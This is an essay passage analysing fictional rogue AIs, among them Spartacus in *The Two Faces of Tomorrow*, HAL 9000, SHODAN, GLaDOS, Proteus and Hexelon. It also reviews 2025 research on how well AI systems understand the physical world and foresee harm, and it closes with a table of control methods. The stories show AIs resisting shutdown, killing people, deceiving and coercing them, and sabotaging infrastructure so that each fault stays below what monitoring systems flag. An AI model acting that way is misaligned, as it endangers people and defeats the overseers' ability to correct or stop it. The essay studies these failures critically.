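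After the accident on the Moon, the authorities consider removing HESPER and stopping the research. But many people no longer want to live without what HESPER does for them, and the problems TITAN has to handle will only get harder. Dyer would like to go forward and install something with the common sense that FISE is meant to develop, but he worries that a system that learns so much may also acquire a survival drive. The reviewer TC (1999), in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, describes the premise that intelligence probably brings self-awareness, which probably brings a survival instinct, which could lead the machine to remove possible threats, including people.

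A program could start protecting its power supply without being aware of itself. If it learns which conditions allow it to finish its work, it can discover that it finishes nothing while the power is off. It could then protect its power supply for the same reason that it would protect any other tool.

Dyer proposes to find out on a space station, where a failure can't spread to Earth. The authorities choose a nearly finished orbital city with its own factories. They name it Janus, after the Roman god with two faces, because the result will decide between two futures, one in which people find a way to use more capable AI safely and one in which they stop developing it. Soldiers and scientists move in, along with Laura Fenning, a reporter who had challenged Dyer's confidence in his technology. A new system, Spartacus, runs the station and has repair drones that can reach all of its hardware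 and factories that can make it more parts.

The researchers in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* speed up their experiment by building a survival drive into the computer from the start, instead of waiting to see whether one develops. Then they attack the computer. Dark Horse's page for Yukinobu Hoshino's manga version describes escalating tests on a miniature world that people can destroy if necessary. According to FictionDB, the team's job is to see how far the computer will go to defend itself when they try to shut it down, and Dyer doesn't expect any serious problems.

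This design can answer only one of Dyer's two questions. If people can switch Spartacus off despite its drive to stay on, that gives them some reason to think they could also switch off a future TITAN that developed such a drive by accident. But Spartacus's makers gave it the drive, so nothing it does on Janus can show how likely TITAN is to develop one by accident.

At first, life on the station is very pleasant, and the residents can see why anyone would want a system like this. Then, according to the issue-by-issue synopses of Hoshino's version in MyComicShop's *Two Faces of Tomorrow (1997) comic books*, Dyer switches off one of the main power supplies, and Spartacus finds another route for the electricity. When he closes the other routes, it builds new ones. When he physically disconnects the supply, it sends drones to repair the connection.

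Up to this point, Spartacus is good at maintenance but has no idea that people exist. It sees a run of faults and fixes them, as its makers intended. Then it learns that such faults have a source, and that it can prevent them by dealing with it. Its drones tap directly into the station's fusion reactor. It begins to anticipate what the scientists will do, including their decision to send in the Marines, and it makes a drone that explodes. By the time people start dying, it has concluded that its survival depends on eliminating whatever keeps interfering.

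Some of the scientists want to load higher-level software into Spartacus because they think it will behave better if it understands what human life is like, while the soldiers want to wipe it out before it can learn anything else. Hogan's characters are thus having the same dispute as Hogan and Surlak-Ramsey. For most of the book, events support the soldiers' view, since every lesson makes Spartacus a better fighter.

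Spartacus then cuts the humans' communications and puts up a barrier around its own systems. The station is in danger of breaking in two, and the authorities start a nuclear countdown that leaves Dyer 28 minutes to make Spartacus understand that they need to cooperate. Meanwhile, Spartacus has been wondering what the things attacking it are. It works out that they are thinking beings who want to survive, as it does, and it stops fighting them. Daily Kos calls this a happy ending against nearly impossible odds.

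As its understanding grows, Spartacus becomes more dangerous and then less so. While it knows nothing about people, it is a nuisance to anyone who wants to turn off the power. It kills once it knows that something is causing its troubles, and becomes safe when it knows what that something is. The warning on Pi's book covers only the increase in danger.

TC was disappointed that the fight takes over so early and leaves the opening question about AI unanswered. The complaint is fair to the extent that Spartacus's change of heart is lucky. Learning that an enemy has a mind tells you something useful about him, but it isn't by itself a reason to spare him. Hogan has Spartacus draw the generous conclusion, but other writers have imagined machines that understand people well and treat them worse because of it.

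### A game, a body and a space probe

The computer in John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) never learns the difference between a simulated war and a real one. The computer, WOPR, simulates nuclear wars for the military and has recently taken over the launching of real American missiles. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, dials into it, chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. After he disconnects, WOPR keeps playing. It fills the generals' screens with a Soviet attack that isn't happening and starts searching for the real launch codes so that it can win. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is, and nobody manages to explain. David gets it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, the game that Donald Michie's matchboxes learned, and it finds that two good players always draw. It then runs through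 its plans for nuclear war, finds that none of them wins either, and gives up. WOPR is safe at the end because of what it has learned about games, though it still doesn't know what a missile does to a city.

In *Demon Seed* (1977), the film of Dean Koontz's novel, the machine understands people but is held back by having no body of its own. USC ICT's *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2008), a humorous series by the AI researcher David Pynadath, describes the methods of Proteus IV, a supercomputer that finds a cure for leukaemia and refuses to help its owners mine the sea floor. Proteus takes over the automated house of its creator, Alex Harris, and imprisons his wife, Susan, because it wants her to bear its child. When she threatens to kill herself, it judges correctly that she is bluffing. To break her resistance, it shows her a realistic simulation of the death of Amy, a young girl who visits the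 house. Amy is unharmed. Pynadath notes that equipment meant to help people at home gives a hostile machine good ways to act and a respectable reason for having them. The owners shut Proteus down, but by then the child has been born. Proteus believes that people who ignored a machine will find it harder to ignore the child. Better knowledge of human beings would not have made Proteus safer, because it used what it knew to work out which threats would succeed.

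In Douglas Preston's *The Kraken Project* (2014), a program has to understand the physical world to do its job. According to Pan Macmillan, NASA is building a probe to land in the Kraken Mare, a sea on Saturn's moon Titan, where conditions are too unstable for ordinary software. The programmer Melissa Shepherd writes Dorothy, an AI that can modify itself. Miscalculations lead to a catastrophe during testing, and Dorothy escapes into the internet, where what she finds traumatises and enrages her. A former CIA agent is after her, as are two Wall Street traders who want to turn her into a trading program. As the chase closes in, nobody knows whether she means to save humanity or wipe it out. Preston reverses the usual order of events, because Dorothy is first prepared for a physical environment and then becomes dangerous through meeting people online.

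### How a program gets hands

A program that knows all about fire may still have no way to light one. Pi manages it in one house, and Proteus controls a house that its victim's husband had already automated. A novelist who wants the program to threaten more people has to give it machines in far more places. In *Please Don't Let the AI Read This* (September 2026), Alan Safahi describes how he solved this problem for his novel *Utopia: The First Awakening*. People give his superintelligence, Hexelon, a job rather than an army. It runs factories, power grids, water plants and hospitals, with maintenance robots in every substation, and people regard all this as good service.

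One man then changes a line of Hexelon's code so that it proceeds without waiting for human approval. Before he wakes up, the maintenance robots have cut the power across a continent. The survivors later shut down the network everywhere at once, in about two minutes, but ten thousand machines still act on orders Hexelon gave them long before.

Safahi's most instructive episode, the second of Hexelon's three assaults, depends on very ordinary knowledge. Microscopic machines get into transformers, water filters and hospital generators through routine maintenance. Each fault stays small enough for the monitoring systems to classify it as normal. One transformer appears worn, and a water plant runs slightly below capacity but within the day's allowance. A hospital generator shows an irregularity, so the automatic system books an inspection in two weeks. The damage becomes permanent in about ninety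 hours, roughly ten days before the inspector would arrive.

To plan this, Hexelon has to know how electrical and water systems fail and what maintenance staff ignore. HESPER knew too little about people's habits and expectations, and would have spared the survey crew if it had known more. Hexelon knows a lot about them and uses that knowledge against people. Safahi stresses that Hexelon feels no hatred and simply treats people as variables in a problem. The same understanding can therefore help a system prevent accidents or plan attacks, depending on its goal.

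### Grounding and common sense

Hogan's simulated kitchen illustrates a real difficulty that had occupied AI researchers for decades. Part of it is what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a computer to somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads the learner to more symbols and never to the things they stand for, and Pi has the same trouble with the word "outside".

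The other part is common sense, which is hard to supply mainly because there is so much of it. Researchers collected small problems that any adult can solve, and *Common Sense Problem Page*, by Miller and Morgenstern, lists some of them with variants. One problem, which could have come from Hector's kitchen, is to explain how a cook cracks an egg on the edge of a bowl. The explanation must also predict what happens if the bowl is made of paper or is upside down, or if the cook tries it with a coconut. Someone who has cracked eggs can answer all of these at once without having tried any of the variants, but a program that has only a rule for cracking eggs can't.

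Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, thought that the way out was to write the knowledge down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to put several million everyday facts into a form that software could reason with. The Future of Things gives an example involving a search for pictures of someone smiling. Cyc could find a photograph whose caption mentions only a man helping his daughter take her first step, by the following reasoning:

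1. A daughter is a child, and parents love their children.
2. A child's first step is a milestone.
3. People become happy when someone they love reaches a milestone.
4. Happy people smile, so the man is probably smiling.

The same method would keep the cat out of the incinerator. Fire kills animals, owners are usually fond of their cats, and people don't want anyone to kill an animal they are fond of.

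Lenat applied this view to the famous rogue computer HAL in "From 2001 to 2001: Common Sense and the Mind of HAL", an essay in the collection *HAL's Legacy* (1997). To build a HAL, he wrote, people would first enter the millions of facts and rules of thumb that everybody shares. The program could then learn to use English, and after that it could read and ask questions to add to its knowledge. It would have to make discoveries by experiment only when it reached the edge of what people know. Lenat's explanation for why HAL kills the crew is that nobody had ever told it that killing people is worse than lying to them. Like HESPER, HAL is a capable system that lacks an obvious fact.

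The recipe ran into Hector's problem on a much larger scale. Every generalisation had exceptions, and nobody could say when the list would be complete. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who sympathised with Lenat, warned that the work would take a thousand person-years. Lenat hoped that fifty people could do it in twenty years, but when the deadline passed, Cyc still couldn't do what he had promised. Minsky also considered another route in a section of *PART VI. COMMON SENSE* (Minsky, 2005) titled "Could we build a Baby-Machine?". Such a machine would start with little knowledge and learn the rest as a child does.

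Language models reached Lenat's goal by a method closer to his second step, and skipped the first. They learned from text. People seldom write down that a cat should survive its flea treatment, but an enormous amount of writing about cats assumes it. A present-day assistant asked about fleas gives sensible advice about treatments and vacuuming, and can also explain why the paper bowl won't work. Harnad's dictionary is a misleading comparison in one respect, because the people who wrote the text had bodies and kitchens, and the patterns in their writing carry a good deal of information about both.

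But answering a question about an egg is different from noticing the egg while doing something else. Every action has countless consequences, and an agent has to pick out the few that matter without considering all the others, which AI researchers call the frame problem. A person's question solves part of this problem by pointing to the thing that matters. Even HESPER might have hesitated if the survey crew had asked whether it was all right to bombard a place where people were standing, but they had no reason to ask.

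### What AI systems know about the physical world

Tests from 2025 suggest that AI systems had learned much more about the physical world from text than from video. For the Physics-IQ benchmark, published that January, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 simple events involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. They filmed each event twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. They then gave AI video generators the start of each clip and had them generate the next five seconds. A score of 100% would mean that the generated video matched the real one as closely as two real takes matched each other. The best model scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones but scored only about 10%, so videos that looked realistic were not necessarily physically accurate.

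Researchers at Meta tested AI systems with a method that psychologists use with babies. They showed a system pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured which departed more from its predictions. In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, a model trained on ordinary video, picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one standard test. V-JEPA predicts a compressed description of what comes next rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as flickering leaves and keep track of objects. Models that predicted pixels, and models that reasoned in words about what they saw, did little better than chance. Four months later Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complicated scenes. Most systems again scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people got nearly all of it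 right.

Meta also used this kind of learning to control a robot. V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It therefore got most of its knowledge from watching video, whereas Hector learned about his kitchen by breaking eggs in it. The result is a world model, a system that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a particular movement. Given a picture of the goal, it predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, chooses the one that ends closest to the picture, and repeats this after every step. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully in 65% to 80% of attempts.

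Language models did less well when they had to steer a machine. In October 2025 Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which a model has to use a robot vacuum cleaner to deliver butter to someone in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot remotely averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning movements over several steps and dealing with social matters.

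Models had mixed results at foreseeing harm, which is a separate skill from fetching butter. In March 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a benchmark named after the writer who devised the laws of robotics. They built it partly from hospital reports of real injuries, which they turned into situations where a robot might do something undesirable. A model has to judge whether an action is acceptable, and the researchers compare its answers with people's. With the best set of written rules, the top model agreed with people 84.3% of the time. HESPER could not have come close to that, but the model still disagreed with people in about one case out of six.

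IS-Bench, from June 2025, resembles the accident on the Moon more closely because nobody asks the model about safety. It gives the model a household job in a simulator, and dangers arise as the model works. The 161 scenarios contain 388 risks, and the test checks whether the model takes each precaution at the right moment, for example by turning off a stove after cooking. Models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families often completed the job but missed the precaution. When the researchers told them to think about safety, they took more precautions but often failed to finish the job.

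Andrew Hundt and colleagues found cruder failures in a 2025 study in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. They asked several language models whether a robot should carry out various instructions, and every model approved at least one that could cause serious harm. Models tended to accept an instruction to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Moving a cane is easy, but recognizing the danger requires considering what its owner is about to do without it. These models date from around 2023 and 2024, and the other tests also used systems several generations older than those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. The kinds of mistake are more informative, because they show that a system can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it in the middle of a task.

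For accidents, the evidence favours Hogan. A system that is good at reaching goals but poor at noticing side effects is dangerous even without hostility, and robots in the tests repeatedly showed this combination. Better understanding should reduce this kind of harm if the system applies it without being prompted. Unlike HESPER, which could calculate an impact on the Moon but didn't know that people mind being hit, the models of 2025 could explain at length why people mind but were much worse at predicting what a falling object would do.

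Surlak-Ramsey has the stronger argument about deliberate harm through machines. A hostile program that can't predict where a robot arm will end up will attack clumsily, which gives people some protection, but world models like V-JEPA 2 are steadily removing it. That protection was never very strong, because a crude method may be enough, as Pi's fire shows, and because a program can persuade a person to do the physical work and supply the practical knowledge it lacks. Ignorance of the physical world doesn't prevent harm inside computers at all. Pi, for example, breaks into Gabe's bank account while she still believes that he is a piece of software.

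Developers can't easily give a system only the knowledge that prevents accidents. To turn off the stove at the right moment, a household robot has to know that an unattended stove can start a fire, and a program trying to burn down Gabe's house would need to know the same thing.

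## How do HAL 9000, SHODAN and GLaDOS go wrong?

The three machines to which the publisher compares Pi understand the physical world. HAL 9000 knows that a man can't breathe in a vacuum, and SHODAN and GLaDOS know how to kill people with robots and gas. They go wrong because of the orders and rules they work under. HAL's superiors give him conflicting orders. A hacker removes the ethical rules that had kept SHODAN harmless. GLaDOS is murderous from the start, and the people around her add a conscience only after she has attacked them.

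### HAL 9000

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are hibernating. HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts bring it inside and find nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake, but HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where he can't hear them, and agree to disconnect him if he turns out to be wrong, but he reads their lips through the window.

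When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL kills him with a pod. While Bowman is out in another pod to recover the body, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping men, then refuses to let Bowman back in. HAL tells him that the mission is too important for him to put at risk, and that he knows the astronauts were planning to disconnect him. This dialogue appears in Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory units one by one. HAL pleads with him, admits he is afraid, and finally sings a song from his earliest lessons.

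As HAL falls silent, a recording plays in which an official explains that the Discovery is following up a signal from an alien object on the Moon, and that only HAL has known this during the voyage. The timing strongly suggests a link between the secret and the murders, but nobody in the film mentions one. Viewers also can't tell whether HAL made an honest mistake about the antenna or invented the fault to cut the crew off from Earth.

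Kubrick removed the narration from *2001* bit by bit, and he told the critic Joseph Gelmis that some ambiguity was valuable because it let audiences fill in the film for themselves. But in the same interview, in Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, he said that HAL "had an acute emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of ...". Kubrick believed that a machine cleverer than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop something like fear, love, hate and envy, and could therefore have a nervous breakdown.

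This explains why HAL reacts so badly to being caught in a mistake, but not why he made one. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, gives the cause in his novel of *2001*. A "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" is slowly destroying HAL's integrity, and he starts to make mistakes, which he would deny if anyone asked. According to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?*, early drafts of the film script already suggested that the authorities had ordered HAL to withhold the mission's true purpose.

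Clarke explained the problem fully in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL was built to process information accurately and report it without concealment, but officials told him to keep a secret from two men who talked to him all day and relied on his answers. He couldn't do both while the men were there to ask questions. His makers had also prepared him to finish the mission alone if the crew became unable to. With the crew dead, he would have nobody to deceive and could still reach Jupiter, so murder satisfied all his instructions unless one of them ranked the men's lives above the rest.

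The film *2010* (1984) contains a good test of this explanation. A second crew needs the Discovery's engines to get away from Jupiter, and HAL will probably not survive. Some of the crew would rather not tell him. His designer, Dr Chandra, finally does, and HAL thanks him for the truth and carries out the plan. HAL's cooperation would be hard to explain if a survival drive had caused his earlier malfunction.

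Kubrick's and Clarke's accounts fit together fairly well. The secret HAL keeps from the crew causes his first mistake, and his belief that he can't make mistakes turns it into a catastrophe. Clarke's account suggests that the officials could have fixed the problem by letting HAL tell the crew, while Kubrick's suggests that HAL needed to accept that he could be wrong, because he would eventually have made a mistake even without the secret.

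*Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy* (Szczerbakiewicz, 2026), a study of HAL as a hostile AI assistant, opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws. A robot must first keep people from harm, then obey orders, and only then protect itself. HAL has the same concerns but puts his orders, and perhaps his own survival, above the crew. Under Asimov's ranking, he would still have faced the conflict over the secret, but he could not have killed to end it.

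### Could HAL be guilty?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered HAL's responsibility in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which the MIT Press Reader republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). In English and American law, murder requires a guilty state of mind as well as a killing. That state can be a purpose, a belief or negligence, and it need not involve any feeling, so even an unemotional character like Mr Spock of *Star Trek* could commit murder.

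Dennett thought some computers already had simple purposes and beliefs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, it found moves its designers had not, so it deserved credit for winning. But nobody could blame it for anything, because no move on a chessboard is a crime and the machine had no way even to think of cheating. Dennett also required a responsible agent to have thoughts about its own thoughts, such as beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, and Deep Blue had hardly any of these.

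HAL can observe his own mind. He tells Bowman that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission, and that he finds certain rumours difficult to put out of his mind. A mind that can watch itself can also deceive itself and others. While Bowman is on his way to disconnect him, HAL professes the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. He may mean it, or he may be trying anything that might save him, and Dennett thinks HAL couldn't mean it at all unless he were also able to say it without meaning it.

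Since HAL could be guilty, Dennett considers the excuses that people offer in court. One is insanity. If HAL has internal states that function like emotions, they could break down as human emotions do, and he would be less responsible for the result. Another is brainwashing. Clarke writes that HAL was "trained for his mission", and training can go so far that its subject no longer responds to reasons or new evidence. Dennett sees only one sign of this, which is that HAL makes a mistake even though he is supposedly unable to.

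Dennett considered HAL's supposed inability to make mistakes the weakest point in Clarke's story. The H in HAL stands for "heuristically", and a heuristic program saves time by taking chances instead of checking every possibility, so it must sometimes fail, however rarely. Dennett quotes Alan Turing, who observed in 1946 that a machine can't be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible. If Turing was right, HAL was certain to make a mistake eventually, even though his makers had led him to believe he couldn't.

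Dennett develops the excuse of duress, which covers killing in self-defence, further than any other. He argues that disconnecting HAL was assault and not murder, because Bowman removes the memory units intact and somebody could put them back. But in the novel HAL expects to fall into "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". If his trainers never told him that he could wake up again, he may have had an excuse for treating disconnection as a threat to his life. He may also have believed that the mission would fail without him, and Dennett leaves the jury to ask what they would do if they valued the mission above everything else.

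This defence works much better for Poole's death than for the others. The three sleeping men had not threatened anyone or agreed to anything. HAL might have expected them to side with Bowman when they woke, but a court would not excuse a human defendant for killing people over what they might decide later. Dennett also lists negligence among the guilty states, and the officials who ordered the secrecy are better candidates for it than HAL, because they gave an untested instruction to a machine that controlled five men's air supply.

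### SHODAN

SHODAN (Sentient Hyper-Optimized Data Access Network) comes from *System Shock*, a video game by Looking Glass Technologies that appeared in September 1994 (Kautz, 2024, *30 years of "System Shock"*). She manages the TriOptimum Corporation's Citadel Station, which orbits Saturn. According to MobyGames' *System Shock*, a hacker breaks into the company's network in 2072 and gets caught. Edward Diego, a TriOptimum executive, offers to drop the charges and give him a valuable neural implant if he hacks into SHODAN. The hacker removes her ethical constraints, receives the implant and spends six months in a healing coma. When he wakes, SHODAN has taken over the station, reprogrammed its robots, killed most of the crew and turned the survivors into mutants and cyborgs.

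Diego's motive is less clear than his bargain. In a forum thread called *System Shock 1 Story Question*, a man who said he was one of the game's programmers guessed that Diego wanted to use SHODAN in a power struggle inside the company. He added that there was no real answer if the writers hadn't put one in the game. On his reading, Diego removed the constraints to make SHODAN more obedient to him, but the constraints may have been what made her willing to obey anyone.

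Removing a machine's constraint against killing people doesn't give it a reason to kill, so the writers have SHODAN reconsider her priorities as soon as she is free to. She already controls everything aboard Citadel, and she decides that she is a god and that humans are insects. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Girl Who Wanted To Be God* (2009), the critic Kieron Gillen treats this choice as the main difference between her and HAL. HAL malfunctions and is a victim, whereas SHODAN gets a free choice for the first time and likes what she chooses. Gillen sees her as a former slave who is determined never to be a victim again.

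Gillen takes SHODAN at her word, but Dennett's test for brainwashing suggests a different reading. A stranger broke into her mind and cut out part of it without her consent. She can still plan brilliantly, but no evidence shakes her belief that she is a god, even when one man with a pipe and some stolen guns is ruining all her plans. By Dennett's standard, a mind that can no longer respond to such evidence is less responsible than it was. The 2023 remake supports this view, because the player ends the threat by restoring her constraints, and she goes back to running the station peacefully. The original designers had wanted to offer that ending as a choice but found it too difficult to build.

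SHODAN has far more ways of acting on the world than HAL. She tells the hacker that she rules her level of the station "with cameras as my eyes and nodes as my hands." She controls the lifts, doors and robots, has a virus that transforms human bodies, and intends to fire the station's mining laser at Earth. The hacker smashes cameras and computer nodes, disables the laser, and keeps her from copying herself into Earth's networks. Then he enters cyberspace, the game's version of the computer's interior, and destroys her.

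SHODAN is much weaker in *System Shock 2* (1999) than in the first game. A starship's crew bring aboard a pod from Citadel that contains a surviving fragment of her. Another computer, Xerxes, runs the ship on behalf of the Many, creatures descended from SHODAN's own experiments. She needs someone to act for her, so she has the player's character, a soldier, fitted with cybernetic implants and sends him instructions while posing as a dead scientist, Dr Polito. Once he has beaten the Many, she betrays him and uses the ship's faster-than-light engine to rebuild reality according to her memories.

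### GLaDOS

GLaDOS (Genetic Lifeform and Disk Operating System) runs the Enrichment Center of a company called Aperture Science in Valve's *Portal* (2007). At first she is only a polite voice guiding a woman called Chell through a series of test chambers, where Chell solves puzzles with a gun that makes linked doorways in walls. The tests become more and more dangerous, and GLaDOS encourages her with promises of cake. After the last test, a moving platform carries Chell towards a fire instead of to her promised reward.

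Chell escapes through maintenance areas and empty offices and reaches the chamber where GLaDOS's huge body hangs from the ceiling. A sphere falls off it, and Chell drops the sphere into an incinerator. GLaDOS then realizes it was the "morality core" that the scientists had installed to make her stop flooding the building with nerve gas. With the core gone, she turns the gas back on, and Chell has six minutes to burn the remaining cores. The player of *Portal* has therefore removed the machine's ethics without knowing it, whereas the player of *System Shock* did so on an executive's orders.

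The core had never made GLaDOS moral, and she was still wearing it when she sent Chell into the fire. In *Lab Rat*, a comic that Valve published to connect the two games, GLaDOS turns on her makers within a fraction of a picosecond each time they start her in early trials, and they shut her down each time. The core then stops her from killing the staff outright, the only kind of murder her makers had seen her attempt. But she still wants the staff dead, and the core still allows dangerous tests, so she makes testing compulsory for all of them, and the tests kill them.

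In *Portal 2* (2011), Chell and a small talking sphere called Wheatley accidentally wake GLaDOS. The building is in ruins and nobody is left to read the results, but she repairs it and goes straight back to testing. Chell then replaces her with Wheatley, who has been friendly so far. Power corrupts him almost at once. He moves GLaDOS into a potato battery and later starts running his own tests. GLaDOS explains that the central machine gives whoever controls it a rush of pleasure when a subject completes a test, but that the effect wears off with repetition.

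The urge to test may therefore come from the job rather than from GLaDOS's personality. Wheatley has a different personality and is much less intelligent, but he behaves much as she did once he has her body and her rewards. Valve's designers deliberately left it vague whether the machine controls GLaDOS. The reward can't explain everything, since she was trying to kill people in the first instant of her existence, before anyone had completed a test for her. But it does explain why the testing continues after the company has gone, because the company built the reward for testing into equipment that still works.

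GLaDOS also learns that Aperture made her from the mind of Caroline, an assistant to its founder, possibly against Caroline's will. Dennett imagined that a HAL might be created as a software copy of a real person, or as a machine whose memories of a human life are all invented. If the machine with invented memories had the same abilities and dispositions as a real person, he argued, it would deserve the same moral standing. The argument seems at least as strong for a copy like GLaDOS, since Caroline really lived. When GLaDOS saves Chell's life at the end, she traces her relief to Caroline and deletes Caroline. She then lets Chell go anyway, because killing Chell has proved too much trouble. GLaDOS still has full control of the building when the game ends, so Chell survives without really stopping her.

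### Do the three form a lineage?

Critics often trace SHODAN and GLaDOS back to HAL, and the designers' accounts partly support this. Greg LoPiccolo, who designed the sound of *System Shock*, added more and more glitches to SHODAN's speech as her mind deteriorated, an idea he took from HAL's failing voice as Bowman disconnects him. He took her stutter from Max Headroom, a computer-generated television host of the 1980s. Gillen goes further and names HAL as the main source for SHODAN's whole character, though he also thinks she became something new.

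A second possible influence on SHODAN is the Guardian, the villain of the fantasy game *Ultima VII* (1992), who interrupts the player with taunts and bad advice. Richard Cobbett suggests him in Rock Paper Shotgun's *The RPG Scrollbars*, partly because the producer Warren Spector worked on both the *Ultima* and *System Shock* series, but admits he doesn't know. Cobbett is more confident that SHODAN influenced GLaDOS. She may have, but Erik Wolpaw, who wrote much of GLaDOS's dialogue, traced her voice to a joke at work. While writing an earlier game, *Psychonauts*, he used a text-to-speech program to read out lines until actors could record them, and his colleagues found it funnier than anything he had written. He later gave the *Portal* team some sample messages in a similar voice. Players grew attached to it, and what began as a few announcements for the first room developed into the main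 character.

Practical problems explain much of the likeness between *System Shock* and *Portal*. The makers of *System Shock* disliked other games' clumsy menus for talking to characters. In Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history of the game, Spector recalls that a colleague, or possibly Spector himself, asked, "Why don't we just kill everyone so there are no conversations?" The *Portal* team didn't have the time or staff to animate human characters. Both teams ended up with an empty building and a voice that could comment on the player through loudspeakers, which was cheap to make and frightening to hear. They could have arrived at this design separately, so the resemblance alone is poor evidence of borrowing.

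In the oral history, the designer Austin Grossman says that SHODAN also came from the design team itself. The designers placed invisible triggers around the station so the game could react to the player's actions, and SHODAN delivered the reactions. Grossman remembers that developers always imagine the player trying to break their game or sneak past something, so the player felt like an enemy to them too. At one stage they wanted to end the game with a fake crash, after which the player's commands would stop working and SHODAN would seem to have entered the real computer.

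In the game *Lego Dimensions* (2015), the heroes distract GLaDOS by introducing her to HAL, a joke about how similar the two characters are.

### Voices

Abrams notes in *What Was HAL?* that Kubrick spent unusual time and care on HAL. Kubrick first recorded the American actor Martin Balsam, decided he sounded too colloquial, and replaced him with Douglas Rain, a Canadian with what Kubrick called a "bland mid-Atlantic accent". HAL sounds as pleasant leaving a man to die as he does playing chess. Some critics heard a homosexual undertone in the voice. When Gelmis asked about it, Kubrick denied intending it and called HAL a "straight" computer.

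SHODAN had no voice in the first edition, which came on floppy disks with no room for recorded speech. Rob Fermier, one of the programmers, remembers that the writers tried to keep her gender ambiguous, although the original logs use "he", "she" and "it". The ambiguity ended when Terri Brosius, the keyboard player in a Boston rock band, recorded the part for the CD version. Another programmer, Greg Travis, recalls the team deciding that SHODAN was male and using a woman's voice to be "creepy or sexist". He says nobody else seems to remember that discussion, so his account is weak evidence of what the team intended.

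Gillen reads SHODAN as a collection of male fears about women, including the possessive mother and the lover who wants a slave. He thinks it would be easy to see her as a misogynist portrait, and that this is part of her power as a pulp villain. His reading suits *System Shock 2*, where she has rebellious children, a woman's face and a soldier to order about. It is less convincing for Looking Glass's original idea of her, since the writers had been avoiding pronouns. According to The Cutting Room Floor's *Unused Messages*, her most famous speech, in which she mocks the player as a creature of meat and bone, began as a sound-card test in the CD installer. The second game's makers moved it into the introduction.

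GLaDOS was designed to be female, and critics have regularly compared her to a passive-aggressive girlfriend. Wolpaw compared her to Livia Soprano, the manipulative mother in *The Sopranos*. The actress Ellen McLain imitated a speech synthesiser, but the writers' rule was that GLaDOS should talk like a person and never joke about nuts and bolts. Her humour comes from this mismatch, as when she treats a lethal test as a minor matter of workplace policy. Cobbett thinks the comedy makes the horror in *Portal* more frightening by contrast. It also helps GLaDOS control Chell, who follows instructions for most of the game because they sound like harmless corporate nonsense.

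### Three faults, and Pi's

The three machines have different faults, and the remedy for one would not work for another. Restoring SHODAN's constraints returns her to a state in which she did her job safely. HAL also worked safely at first, but he had lost no constraints, so his superiors would have had to withdraw an order instead. GLaDOS was never safe, so her makers would have had to change what she wanted or give up the project.

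The warning signs differ as well. HAL could have passed any test that didn't require him to keep a secret from his crew. SHODAN could have passed every test until the day Diego sent in the hacker, so her safety depended on who could access her code. GLaDOS failed immediately and repeatedly, and Aperture kept going after adding a new attachment, which is one of the sharper points in *Portal*'s satire of companies.

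Pi attacks Gabe because she has a false belief about what he is, whereas HAL, SHODAN and GLaDOS all know that they are dealing with human beings. Like HAL, she has reason to fear someone who can cut the power. The comic tone and the quarrels make her more like GLaDOS. She is least like SHODAN, because in *Little Computer People* the programmer has the god complex.

The largest practical difference is how much of their surroundings the machines control at the start. Before anything went wrong, an institution had put HAL 9000 in control of a ship, SHODAN of a station and GLaDOS of a laboratory, including the cameras, doors and air. Their victims live inside these places and mostly can't leave. Pi starts with some servers in a house and a modem, and she has to search the Web to find out where Gabe lives. He can walk out of his front door whenever he likes.

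## What do the stories suggest about controlling such a program?

The stories describe many ways of losing control of a program, but they can't show how likely each one is. Their characters mostly try six methods of control: switching the program off, confining it, building rules into it, sending another program after it, testing it somewhere sealed, and raising it well or reasoning with it. The results vary more than the genre's reputation suggests.

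| Work | Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Off switch | Works, after four deaths | Bowman can still reach HAL's memory units by hand |
| "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | Off switch | Works | Joe is a single household machine and doesn't defend himself |
| *Colossus* (1966) | No off switch, by design | Fails | The makers shut out everyone, including themselves |
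| *Robopocalypse* (2011) | Confinement | Fails | Archos controls the air in the sealed room |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Built-in rule | Backfires | The robots obey the rule perfectly, and it is a bad rule |
| *I, Robot* (film, 2004) | Built-in rule | Fails | The computer reinterprets its safety laws |
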